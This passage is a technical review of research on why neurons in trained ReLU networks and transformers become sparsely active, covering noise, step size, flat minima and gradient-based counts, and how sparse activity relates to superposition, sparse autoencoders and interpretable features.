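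Their measurements of negative pre-activations in several trained ReLU models also imply active fractions of 11% in a 124-million-parameter language model, 20% in an image transformer, 29% in a plain network without normalisation and 56% in a ResNet with batch normalisation. They attribute the higher ResNet figure to batch normalisation, which resets average pre-activations to zero. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that removing batch normalisation from ResNet-18 left the active fraction about the same in most layers.

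The drift argument also applies less directly to transformers. Their MLPs receive normalised vectors with positive and negative entries, not the output of a ReLU, so a positive gradient doesn't have to lower every weight. Transformers also have residual connections, which can change the outcome. When Shvetsov and colleagues added one to their small ReLU network, the weights drifted in much the same way, but the active fraction rose from about 40% to about 60%.

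## Noise, large steps and flat minima as explanations

The theorem on the first gradient step doesn't explain what keeps neurons inactive for the rest of training. Other explanations involve noise, meaning random disturbances of a network's inputs, labels or weights, which can act at every step. They rely on the fact that when a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is well below zero, a small disturbance leaves its output at zero, so the neuron passes none of the disturbance on.

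Suppose noise raises or lowers a pre-activation by 0.5 with equal probability:

| Pre-activation | Output without noise | Outputs with noise | Average output with noise | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 or 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.145 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The neuron at −1 blocks the noise and the neuron at 1 passes all of it on. The two neurons near zero block part of it, but their average output rises because ReLU cuts off downward movements and lets upward ones through.

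An inactive neuron makes the network less sensitive to noise in the weights. Small changes to its input weights leave its output at zero, and changes to its output weights have no effect because the layer multiplies them by zero. If noise raises the loss, training can limit the increase by activating neurons only where they lower the loss by more than their sensitivity to noise raises it.

### Noise in the inputs

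Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added Gaussian noise to images and trained a network to reconstruct the originals. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, 10,000 of them in the main experiments. The images were the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, each represented by either its raw pixels or 256 numbers computed by another image network.

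Let r be the error in one of the network's outputs without noise, and ξ the change that noise causes in that output. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\xi)^2\right] = r^2 - 2r\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$$

The last term grows with the disturbance that each neuron passes on, the quantity in the last column of the table. From the two noise terms, Bricken and colleagues derive three pressures on a neuron:

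- It should be inactive on most inputs, with a pre-activation far below zero.
- When it is active, its pre-activation should be far above zero, so that noise can't switch it off.
- It should respond to different aspects of the input from other neurons, so that the same noise doesn't disturb many neurons together.

A neuron can't achieve the second aim by making its input weights larger, because that amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

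The trained networks behaved as predicted. With more noise in the inputs, fewer neurons were active on each input, and the number of active neurons varied less from batch to batch. The biases became negative, which kept neurons off by default, but no neuron died. A version in which all neurons shared a single bias was about as sparse and performed about as well. With the strongest noise, activity dropped late because the weights first had to shrink and the biases, which started at zero, had to become negative enough to keep neurons off.

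When Bricken and colleagues trained a network with noise and then continued training without it, the activations stayed sparse, and final performance was worse only at the highest noise levels.

The size of the noise seems to matter. An older analysis treats very weak noise as a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty instead of actual noise did not produce sparse activations. Real noise can push a neuron's input across zero, which the weak-noise approximation does not capture.

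This result is hard to apply to transformers, mainly because the experimenters added the noise themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that standard training includes no such noise, yet T5 and ViT become sparse anyway.

### Noise in the labels

Random labels have a similar effect. In the experiments of *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, each time an example came up, the training procedure replaced its label with a newly drawn random one with probability p, so the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels.

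| Task | Layer measured | p | Active without noise | Active with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a smaller cube inside it | 240 neurons | 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| MNIST digits | 600 neurons | 0.1 | 25% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, with ResNet-20 | 4,096 neurons | 0.1 | 46.9% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 experiment used label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over all classes, instead of changing labels at random. On the cube task, noise cut the test error from 49% to 21%. In ResNet-20, accuracy was slightly above 92% with and without smoothing, so a lower active fraction does not always improve performance.

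The MNIST networks were trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each digit, which gave sparser activations than the usual cross-entropy loss. The drop to 6% may therefore be larger than label noise would cause in an ordinary classifier.

#### Shrinking weights and silent neurons

The paper proves that when a network gets a binary label wrong, a small enough gradient step reduces the sum of the squared weights in every layer. The proof uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so shrinking the weights brings a wrong output closer to zero and reduces the error.

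But smaller weights don't by themselves make neurons inactive. To find the cause, the paper studies the extreme case of entirely random labels. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and the neurons have no biases, a neuron that is inactive on x is active on −x, so no neuron can be inactive on every input, even though the weights shrink towards zero. With biases, the neurons become inactive on almost all inputs because the biases keep drifting downward.

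Step size can affect sparsity as much as biases do. For a network without biases, where each input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the paper proves that large steps make every hidden neuron inactive, while small enough steps leave about half or more active on each input.

The result about shrinking weights applies to ReLU networks of any architecture, but the theorems about purely random labels cover only a single neuron or a single hidden layer. Language modelling may have a counterpart to label noise, since the same words can have many reasonable continuations and even a very good model often gives the actual next token a low probability. No experiment in the paper tests this, and it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ViT also becomes sparse when trained on image labels, which are much more predictable.

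In the MNIST experiment, training reduced the active fraction from 50% to 25% even without label noise. The paper therefore raises the question of whether SGD itself favours sparse activations.

### Large steps and the noise of SGD

SGD is noisy because it calculates each update from a small random batch of examples, whose gradient differs from the gradient over the whole training set. A larger learning rate makes the resulting random movement of the weights larger. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this noise makes networks sparser if the steps are large enough.

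Large steps can keep the loss from falling. For a single weight θ with the loss θ²/2, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − η. A step size of 0.5 halves the weight, a step size of 2 flips its sign without bringing it closer to zero, and anything above 2 makes it grow. In a neural network, whose loss isn't a parabola, a range of step sizes rather than just one can keep the weights bouncing between the sides of a valley while the loss stays roughly level.

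Andriushchenko and colleagues show that an SGD update on squared-error loss is the same as an update on the full training set with random noise added to the labels. The variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss. The loss stays high during a long phase of large steps, so the noise stays strong too.

#### Which solutions the noise favours

The effect of this noise depends on how the network's output changes with its weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the gradients for neuron i are

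$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} = \sigma(k_i\cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial k_i} = \begin{cases} v_i\,x & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gradients for a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero on every example where the neuron is inactive. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that SGD noise tends to shrink these gradients, measured over the training set. One way to shrink them is to make each neuron active on as few examples as the task allows.

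They support the conjecture with theory for a much simpler model, which multiplies each input by two trainable weights and adds up the results. In this model, this kind of noise drives the weights of unnecessary inputs to zero. In their experiments with it, neither SGD with small steps nor training with large steps but without the noise from random batches found the sparse solution. They only conjecture that the result extends to ordinary networks.

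#### Fewer distinct neurons or fewer active ones

For deep networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a "feature sparsity coefficient", the share of activations that are non-zero and distinct. Neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. If six of ten neurons are active on an input, and four of those six are near-copies of each other, the active fraction is 60% but the coefficient is 30%, because the four near-copies count as one neuron.

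The coefficient can therefore fall because fewer neurons are active on each input or because more neurons do the same thing. In DenseNets, a type of convolutional image network, it was typically 50–60% near the end of the network after training with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from inactive neurons. Better evidence comes from a small two-layer ReLU network, where the number of independent gradient directions fell because activations, rather than weights, became zero.

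Larger steps also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, test error was about 35% with large steps and 60% with small ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether the sparser features caused the improvement.

The effect of step size is relevant to transformers because the learning rate also changed how many neurons Wild and Anderson's language model used. In its first layer, though, the share of neurons in use rose again at the highest learning rate, so larger steps don't always reduce activity. The DenseNet experiments used SGD, while transformers usually train with Adam, and this difference could change the effect of the noise.

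### Training for flatness directly

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Researchers often suppose that SGD noise leads to flat minima, because random movements can push the weights out of a sharp minimum more easily than out of a flat one. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

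Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM made many activations in a two-layer ReLU network exactly zero. The gradient explains part of this. For small ρ, SAM approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. With one example, one output and a squared-error loss, that extra term is

$$\rho\,|r|\,\|\nabla f\|, \qquad \|\nabla f\|^2 = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \left(p_i^2 + v_i^2\|x\|^2\right)$$

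where r is the error in the output and p_i the pre-activation of neuron i. Differentiating it with respect to the input weights of an active neuron gives two parts. One points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and helps to fit the data. The other is

$$\rho\,\frac{|r|}{\|\nabla f\|}\,p_i\,x$$

This part is always a positive multiple of x, so a gradient step that follows it lowers the neuron's pre-activation on x.

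For example, suppose x has length 1, the target is 3, and there are two active neurons with pre-activations 2 and 1 and output weights 1 and −1. The output is 1, so r = −2 and the length of ∇f is √7. With ρ = 0.1, the downward term contributes gradients of 0.15 and 0.08 for the two pre-activations, compared with −2 and 2 from the ordinary loss. The downward term's gradients are small, but they have the same sign for every active neuron.

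Like the push in Li and colleagues' first-step theorem, this push is proportional to the activation. Unlike theirs, it doesn't depend on random output weights, so it can continue for as long as the network makes errors.

#### Low rank is not low activity

In larger models, most of the evidence concerns the rank of the features, which Andriushchenko and colleagues define as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer's vectors. Halfway through ViT-B/16, the rank was 412 after standard training and 346 after training with SAM. At the end of the network, the corresponding ranks were 680 and 617.

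Feature rank, like the effective rank that Szatkowski and colleagues measured, is only indirect evidence of how many neurons are active. Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed that SAM can also silence activations in deep networks, but they describe its overall effect on rank there as more complicated, particularly in networks with residual connections and attention.

Results with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) suggest that searching for flat minima can produce sparsity. Ordinary transformers become sparse without SAM, so explaining their sparsity this way also requires showing that standard training applies a similar pressure toward flat minima.

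### Counting active neurons with gradients

Peng and colleagues connect flatness with activity in ordinary training through an exact formula for the number of active neurons. Take one token with input vector x, and let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of neuron i. If the neuron is active, ReLU has a slope of 1 and the gradient for the input weights k_i is δ_i x. If it is inactive, the slope is 0 and so is the gradient. The squared length of the gradient for all the input weights in the layer is therefore a sum over active neurons only:

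$$G = \|x\|^2 \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \delta_i^2$$

Dividing this total by the average contribution of an active neuron gives the number of active neurons, n:

$$n = \frac{G}{\|x\|^2 \cdot \text{average of } \delta_i^2 \text{ over active neurons}}$$

Here is a layer of six neurons with x = (1, 2, 2), so that ‖x‖² = 9:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | δ | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
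| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.44 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The total is 2.70 and the average over the four active neurons is 0.675, so dividing the total by the average gives 4. Over a whole training set, the same division gives the average number of active neurons per token, as long as the average in the denominator covers every active neuron on every token.

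#### Augmented flatness

The numerator is a squared gradient, and it takes another step to connect it with flatness. Peng and colleagues measure flatness by adding up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which describe how sharply the loss curves. With cross-entropy, the loss on one example is ℓ = −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a single weight θ, differentiating twice and rearranging gives

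$$\left(\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2\ell}{d\theta^2} + \frac{1}{q}\,\frac{d^2q}{d\theta^2}$$

The first term on the right is the curvature of the loss. The second is the curvature of the probability, divided by the probability. Peng and colleagues add up both terms over the weights in question, average the sum over the training set and call the result "augmented flatness". By the equation, this equals the average squared gradient, so it can replace G in the formula for n. Despite the name, a larger value goes with a sharper loss.

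Suppose the model has one weight and q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 1, q is 0.73 and the curvature of the loss is 0.197. The second term is −0.124, so the augmented flatness is 0.072. This equals the square of the gradient, which is −0.269 before squaring. The second term can be negative and more than half as large as the first, so a change in augmented flatness isn't necessarily a change in flatness. Peng and colleagues justify the term as a measure of flatness for a different loss, based directly on the probability of the correct answer. The term also averages to zero if, for each input, the correct answers occur as often as the model's probabilities imply.

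#### A copy of the weights for each token

A transformer uses the same MLP weights for every token in a sequence, so the gradient for those weights is the sum of the gradients from all tokens. These can cancel, so the size of the summed gradient is not a reliable measure of how many times neurons are active. For instance, suppose a neuron is active on two tokens with the same input x = (1, 0), and δ is 0.5 on one and −0.5 on the other. The two gradients δx are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which add up to zero even though the neuron is active twice.

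To avoid this, Peng and colleagues imagine a network that gives each token its own copy of the MLP weights. The copies all have the same values, so the network's output is unchanged, but each copy has a separate gradient. In the example, the two squared gradients are now 0.25 each. Their sum is 0.5, and dividing it by the average of 0.25 gives the correct count, 2.

The formula then holds exactly for transformers, but it describes the flatness of a network with separate copies of the weights, which nobody trains. Any preference of SGD for flat minima applies to the shared weights. In the example, the total is zero for the shared weights and 0.5 for the copies, so the two can differ. Peng and colleagues give the total for the copies a more concrete meaning by relating it to how well the network withstands noise in its hidden vectors.

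### What happens to the ratio during training

Peng and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with ReLU on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, and measured the numerator and denominator of the ratio at checkpoints throughout training. The numerator, augmented flatness, rose when averaged over layers, most strongly at the beginning of training. The denominator rose faster, so the ratio fell, along with the number of active neurons.

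On ImageNet-1k, the model lost some of its sparsity in the later stages of training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the layer normalisation before each MLP caused this. Layer normalisation rescales a token's vector, then multiplies its entries by learned factors. If training makes these factors smaller, ‖x‖² shrinks, which limits the growth of the denominator. The active fraction can then rise again.

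The evidence for this is indirect. In a modified ViT whose factors could not fall below 1, the factors stayed close to 1, which suggests they would otherwise have dropped further. A version without this limit also became sparser than an ordinary ViT, but the improvement was much smaller than with the limit. The experiment without the limit also allowed larger gradients, which made training unstable, so the missing limit may not account for all of the difference.

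Long training doesn't always reduce activity. The active fraction fell slowly in Luo and colleagues' ReLU models but stayed stable in T5, and in this case it rose late in training.

### Does the formula explain the sparsity?

The formula holds throughout training, including at the start, when about half the neurons are active. It would also hold in a network that became denser, so it doesn't explain why activations become sparse.

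Starting from the layer with four active neurons, these two outcomes are equally consistent with the formula:

| | Total, G | Average per active neuron | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.70 | 0.675 | 4 |
| Sparser layer | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Denser layer | 4.00 | 0.50 | 8 |

The total rises by the same amount in both cases, and the number of active neurons depends on how the average changes. Peng and colleagues observed that the average rose faster than the total in ViT, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for why the two quantities change as they do.

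The flatness term rose as the neurons became less active, so by this measure the loss became sharper. This also fits poorly with an explanation based on flat minima, because one might expect the term to fall if training made neurons inactive by moving towards flatter regions. The ratio fell only because its denominator rose by a larger factor.

#### The case for a causal link

Peng and colleagues respond with a conjecture, which they describe as sketchy. They rewrite the formula as a product:

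$$\text{augmented flatness} = n \times \|x\|^2 \times \text{average of } \delta_i^2 \text{ over active neurons}$$

Anything that pushes training towards flat minima must then reduce either the number of active neurons or the other factors. On this view, activations become sparse because sparsity is one way to make the minimum flatter. This explanation could hold even if the flatness term rises, because the term might have risen more if the neurons had stayed active.

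They then argue that the other factors leave little room for improvement. In a network made only of MLPs, these factors depend on the weights and on the activity of the other layers. According to theoretical studies, gradient descent from small initial weights aligns the weight matrices of successive layers, and this alignment already gives the flattest arrangement. Sparsity would then be the main remaining way to increase flatness. They add that SGD's random movements are unlikely to favour the other factors alone. The weights should sometimes reach regions where fewer neurons are active, and may stay there because those regions are flatter.

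The alignment argument covers networks simpler than a transformer, and it doesn't fit the measurements well. If training had already reduced the other factors as far as possible, it is unclear why their product grew so much in ViT. Fitting the data may require this growth, but Peng and colleagues don't show that it does.

In an earlier version of the theory, from 2023, Peng and colleagues proposed that flat minima make a network robust to small changes in its hidden vectors, and that inactive neurons are one source of this robustness. They then tried to rule out other sources. The weight matrices could shrink instead, but earlier research had found that weights tend to grow during training. The gradients could also line up with directions in which a weight matrix has little effect, but their measurements on ViT and T5 suggested that few such directions exist, since most of the non-zero eigenvalues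 they examined differed by at most a factor of 100. For transformers, however, the theory required noise in the weights during training, so it did not fully cover standard training.

### Flat slopes and zero outputs

The derivation depends on the slope of the activation function, not on its output. If another function σ replaces ReLU, the gradient for k_i is δ_i σ′(p_i)x, which is zero wherever the slope σ′ is zero, so the formula counts neurons with a non-zero slope. Peng and colleagues say that a layer has "derivative sparsity" when few of its neurons have a non-zero slope. With ReLU, a neuron has a non-zero slope exactly when it is active, so derivative sparsity is the same as activation sparsity. Derivative sparsity can also reduce the computation needed for training, because the backward pass can skip neurons with zero slope.

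Peng and colleagues designed activation functions that separate the two kinds of sparsity, to find out which one training favours. Each function has a flat stretch with rising curves on both sides. They shifted each function by 1.6 up or down and by 1.6 left or right. The version shifted up and to the right is flat for pre-activations between 0 and 3.2, where it outputs 1.6. It outputs zero only at a pre-activation of about −1.05, where its slope is steep.

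Pre-activations should gather around −1.05 if training favours small activations, and between 0 and 3.2 if it favours zero slopes. Peng and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with all four versions and found that the pre-activations gathered on the flat stretch between 0 and 3.2. In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes were zero and at least 70% of the activations were nonzero.

This is good evidence against the idea that training generally makes activations small. It fits the noise explanation, because a neuron on a flat part of its activation function blocks small disturbances whatever its output is. In a ReLU network, zeros may be common because the function is flat there, rather than because training specifically favors zero outputs.

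However, the test doesn't establish that flat minima are the cause. A neuron on a flat stretch receives no gradient from that token, so the token can't move it away. Neurons could collect there because it is easier to enter than to leave. The experiment also used a modification that Peng and colleagues had added to strengthen the effect. And if pre-activations were spread symmetrically around zero before training, nearly half would fall on the flat stretch between 0 and 3.2 by chance.

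### Making models sparser on purpose

Peng and colleagues used the formula to design three changes to a transformer, each intended to lower the ratio:

- **A lower limit on normalisation factors.** The learned factors before each MLP can't fall below 1, which keeps ‖x‖² large.
- **Extra biases.** Each token position gets its own small trainable vector, which the model adds to the MLP's input. The noise in these vectors' updates is meant to push training towards flatter regions.
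- **JSReLU.** This activation function is z + z²/2 for positive z and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 + z, so it falls as a neuron becomes less active but doesn't vanish near zero.

The slope of squared ReLU also decreases as the activation shrinks, but it approaches zero. At z = 0.1 the slope is 0.2, compared with 1.1 for JSReLU. In preliminary tests, Peng and colleagues found that squared ReLU reduced the number of large activations but left many small non-zero ones. They attribute this to the small slope near zero, which means training does little to push small activations all the way to zero.

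They report relative improvements of at least 36% in sparsity at inference and at least 50% in sparsity during training. As active fractions, these are the results for models trained from scratch:

| Model and data | Training, ordinary | Training, modified | Test, ordinary | Test, modified | Reduction on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 10.4% | 4.6% | 8.7% | 5.5% | 37% |
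| Swin-B, ImageNet-1k | 5.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 28% |
| ViT-L, Places365 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54% |
| ViT-B, part of LAION-400M | 9.0% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 18% |
| T5-Base, C4 | 30.2% | 15.3% | 29.9% | 18.0% | 40% |

The training columns are averages over the whole run, while the test columns are for the final model. Swin-B, an image transformer that restricts attention to small windows, and the LAION model, trained on captioned images, fall well short of the headline figures. Peng and colleagues trained each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

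Most models lost little or no quality. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for ViT-B on ImageNet-1k and by 0.2 for ViT-L, and rose slightly for Swin-B. The loss rose from 0.984 to 1.067 on LAION and fell from 4.88 to 4.78 for T5.

Adding the changes to models that were already trained worked less well. After fine-tuning, T5's active fraction was 19.9% with the changes and 30.4% without them, at almost the same loss. The fine-tuned ViT was denser than before in both cases, at 10.2% with the changes and 12.2% without, and the changes lowered its accuracy by almost three points.

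The gains give the theory only limited support. Changes designed to lower the ratio can reduce activity, but each one also affects training in other ways. JSReLU, for example, alters the gradients directly, whether or not flat minima play any part. In T5, the lower limit on the normalisation factors barely changed their size, so Peng and colleagues credit the other two changes with the improvement.

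The baseline in the T5 experiment was also unusually dense. The ordinary T5-Base had 29.9% of its neurons active, about eleven times the 2.7% that Li and colleagues found in the same architecture. With all three modifications, the share of active neurons was still more than six times that of their unmodified model.

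## What few active neurons imply about sparse features

Gradient effects, noise and flat minima could all make neurons inactive regardless of what those neurons respond to, so we can't infer from them what the few active neurons represent. Interpretability researchers apply a separate idea of sparsity to features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic.

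### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in activation space. For an MLP with 3,072 neurons, a direction is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. The layer's activation vector on a token is then approximately

$$a \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\, d_j$$

where d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant vector. In the sparse-feature picture, n is larger than the number of neurons, but only a few of the f_j are non-zero on any token. The second part is plausible because most properties are rare. As Elhage and colleagues point out, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

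A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. This works because rare features seldom occur together. Suppose a model has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, in a single number h. It can set h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and the model misses both.

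If each of the two features is present independently with probability p, superposition gives an average squared error of 2p². Storing only the first feature would give an error of p, so superposition is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.01, its error is 50 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on artificial data. When features were always present, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, and they stored more as the features became rarer.

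Features can have directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too, an effect called interference.

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons (superposition) must have some polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes superposition as one hypothesised cause of such neurons. They can also occur without superposition. If a layer with two neurons represents two features in the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both neurons respond to both features.

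### Recovering the directions

Dictionary learning is an attempt to find feature directions from activation vectors alone. This is difficult because the same vector can have several explanations. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents French text as (1, 0), Spanish text as (0, 1) and computer code as (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) could mean code with strength 5, or French with strength 3 and Spanish with strength 4. Assuming that few features are present favours the first explanation.

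A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that applies this assumption. It computes the strengths f_j with a layer of ReLU units, usually called latents, and rebuilds the activation vector as the sum above. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, and mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents.

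One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Its direction had coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so looking at single neurons would have missed this feature.

The latent's three largest coefficients were negative. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so these coefficients can only reduce what the constant vector and other features contribute to those neurons. A feature can therefore appear partly as lower activity in some neurons, which a count of active neurons does not reveal.

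### Sparse neurons and sparse features are independent

Take a layer with 3,072 neurons that represents 30,000 features, 20 of which are present on each token. Suppose that each feature activates a random set of neurons and that nothing else activates them. The first two columns of numbers in this table differ only in the size of those sets:

| | Few neurons per feature | Many neurons per feature | Dense features, high threshold |
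|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 30,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| Features present on each token | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Neurons that each feature affects | 4 | 500 | 3,072 |
| Average number of active neurons | 79 | 2,984 | 70 |
| Active fraction | 2.6% | 97% | 2.3% |
| Features that affect each neuron | 39 | 4,883 | 50 |

With four neurons per feature, at most 80 neurons can be active, and the average is slightly lower because some features share neurons. The active fraction is close to that of T5-Base, yet each neuron is used by about 39 features. If each feature instead uses 500 neurons and the features stay equally sparse, the probability that a given neuron is used by none of the 20 active features is (1 − 500/3,072)²⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of neurons are active.

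The last column shows sparse neurons without sparse features. Fifty varying quantities are present on every token, and each neuron takes a randomly weighted sum of them. If the sums follow a standard normal distribution and every neuron has a bias of −2, each neuron is active on 2.3% of tokens.

The activation vector of a sparse ReLU layer is always a weighted sum of a few directions, those of the active neurons, so it trivially fits part of the sparse-feature picture. The picture is substantial only if it includes the claim that a larger set of directions gives a sparser or more meaningful description.

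### Reasons to expect a connection

If a model's features are rare and its neurons detect them, the neurons should be rarely active as well. Another experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* shows this on a small scale. Networks with 40 ReLU neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each of which was either absent or a random number between −1 and 1. A neuron without a bias can handle only the positive or the negative values of a feature, so a neuron dedicated to one feature is active on half the inputs that contain it. This implies the following active fractions:

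| Share of inputs with a given feature | Implied active fraction | Trained neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 50% | Each dedicated to one feature |
| 30% | About 15% | Each dedicated to one feature |
| 0.1% | Below 10% | All highly polysemantic |

The last active fraction follows because about 90% of inputs then contain no features, which leaves every neuron at zero. Rarer features make neurons less active here, but also more polysemantic, because features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference. A lower active fraction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are more single-purpose.

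#### Does sparse activity reduce interference?

Features that share neurons can interfere with each other, but this happens less often when activity is sparse. In the first case of the earlier table, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of a present feature's four neurons also responds to another feature on the same token. In the second case, each of a present feature's 500 neurons also responds to about three other features on the same token, on average.

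But interference can be rarer without being weaker overall. Suppose that every feature present adds 1 to the output of each of its neurons, and that a later layer estimates a feature by averaging those outputs and subtracting their usual level. A feature's presence then raises its estimate by 1. When a feature is absent, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, because averaging over 500 neurons cancels most of the disturbance.

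Interference is low in both cases because only 20 features are present. With 2,000 features, it would be about ten times as large. Interference is a strong reason for features to be sparse and a weaker reason for neurons to be. A layer with 97% of its neurons active has a different disadvantage. ReLU changes few of its values, so the layer behaves much like a single matrix multiplication and can compute little that is new.

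#### Softmax linear units

A more direct way to test the connection is to make activations sparser and see whether neurons become easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this with an activation function called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax factor in SoLU reduces a neuron's output when other neurons in the layer have larger pre-activations. For example, the pre-activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also shrinks a feature less when it uses a single neuron than when it is spread over several, since (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to 0.25 in every entry. SoLU therefore imposes sparsity only approximately, with many values near zero but few exactly zero.

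Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU, and examined 60 random neurons from each. Some of the authors spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule could explain at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Models | Interpretable neurons, standard | Interpretable neurons, SoLU |
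|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers, 50 billion parameters | 33% | 42% |

The gain is large and consistent in the smaller models, but in the largest model the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

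The models did not use SoLU alone, which made them perform like models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this penalty, but it may also have let superposition back in. The normalisation undoes SoLU's shrinking:

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

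The rest of the model receives the same vector in both cases. But the raters judged the activations before normalisation, where the second pattern looks weak. Features that use many neurons could therefore affect the output through small activations that raters overlook.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand text examples and found that weak activations were much more often unrelated to these words after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal, and the rater knew which examples were which. They also regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the model did better once it could again use features that span many neurons.

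It is unclear how much of the gain came from sparsity, because adding the extra layer normalisation without SoLU produced about half the improvement in the 16-layer model. Elhage and colleagues also became more pessimistic about their measure after publication, because a neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active. The experiment suggests that competition between neurons can give their strongest responses a clearer meaning, but it did not test emergent sparsity, in which ReLU neurons become inactive without competing.

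### Why sparse neurons can stay polysemantic

Networks can develop sparse neurons even when the data contains no meaningful features, as in Li and colleagues' image model trained on random pixels. When the data does have structure, sparse neurons may still lack clear meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried to remove superposition by making activations sparse during training, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron per token. This rules out superposition because features can no longer share combinations of neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

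To explain this, they describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data has four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The model can make one prediction when the neuron is on and another when it is off:

| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
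|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's token | One third each for the tokens of B, C and D | 0.82 | 0.50 |
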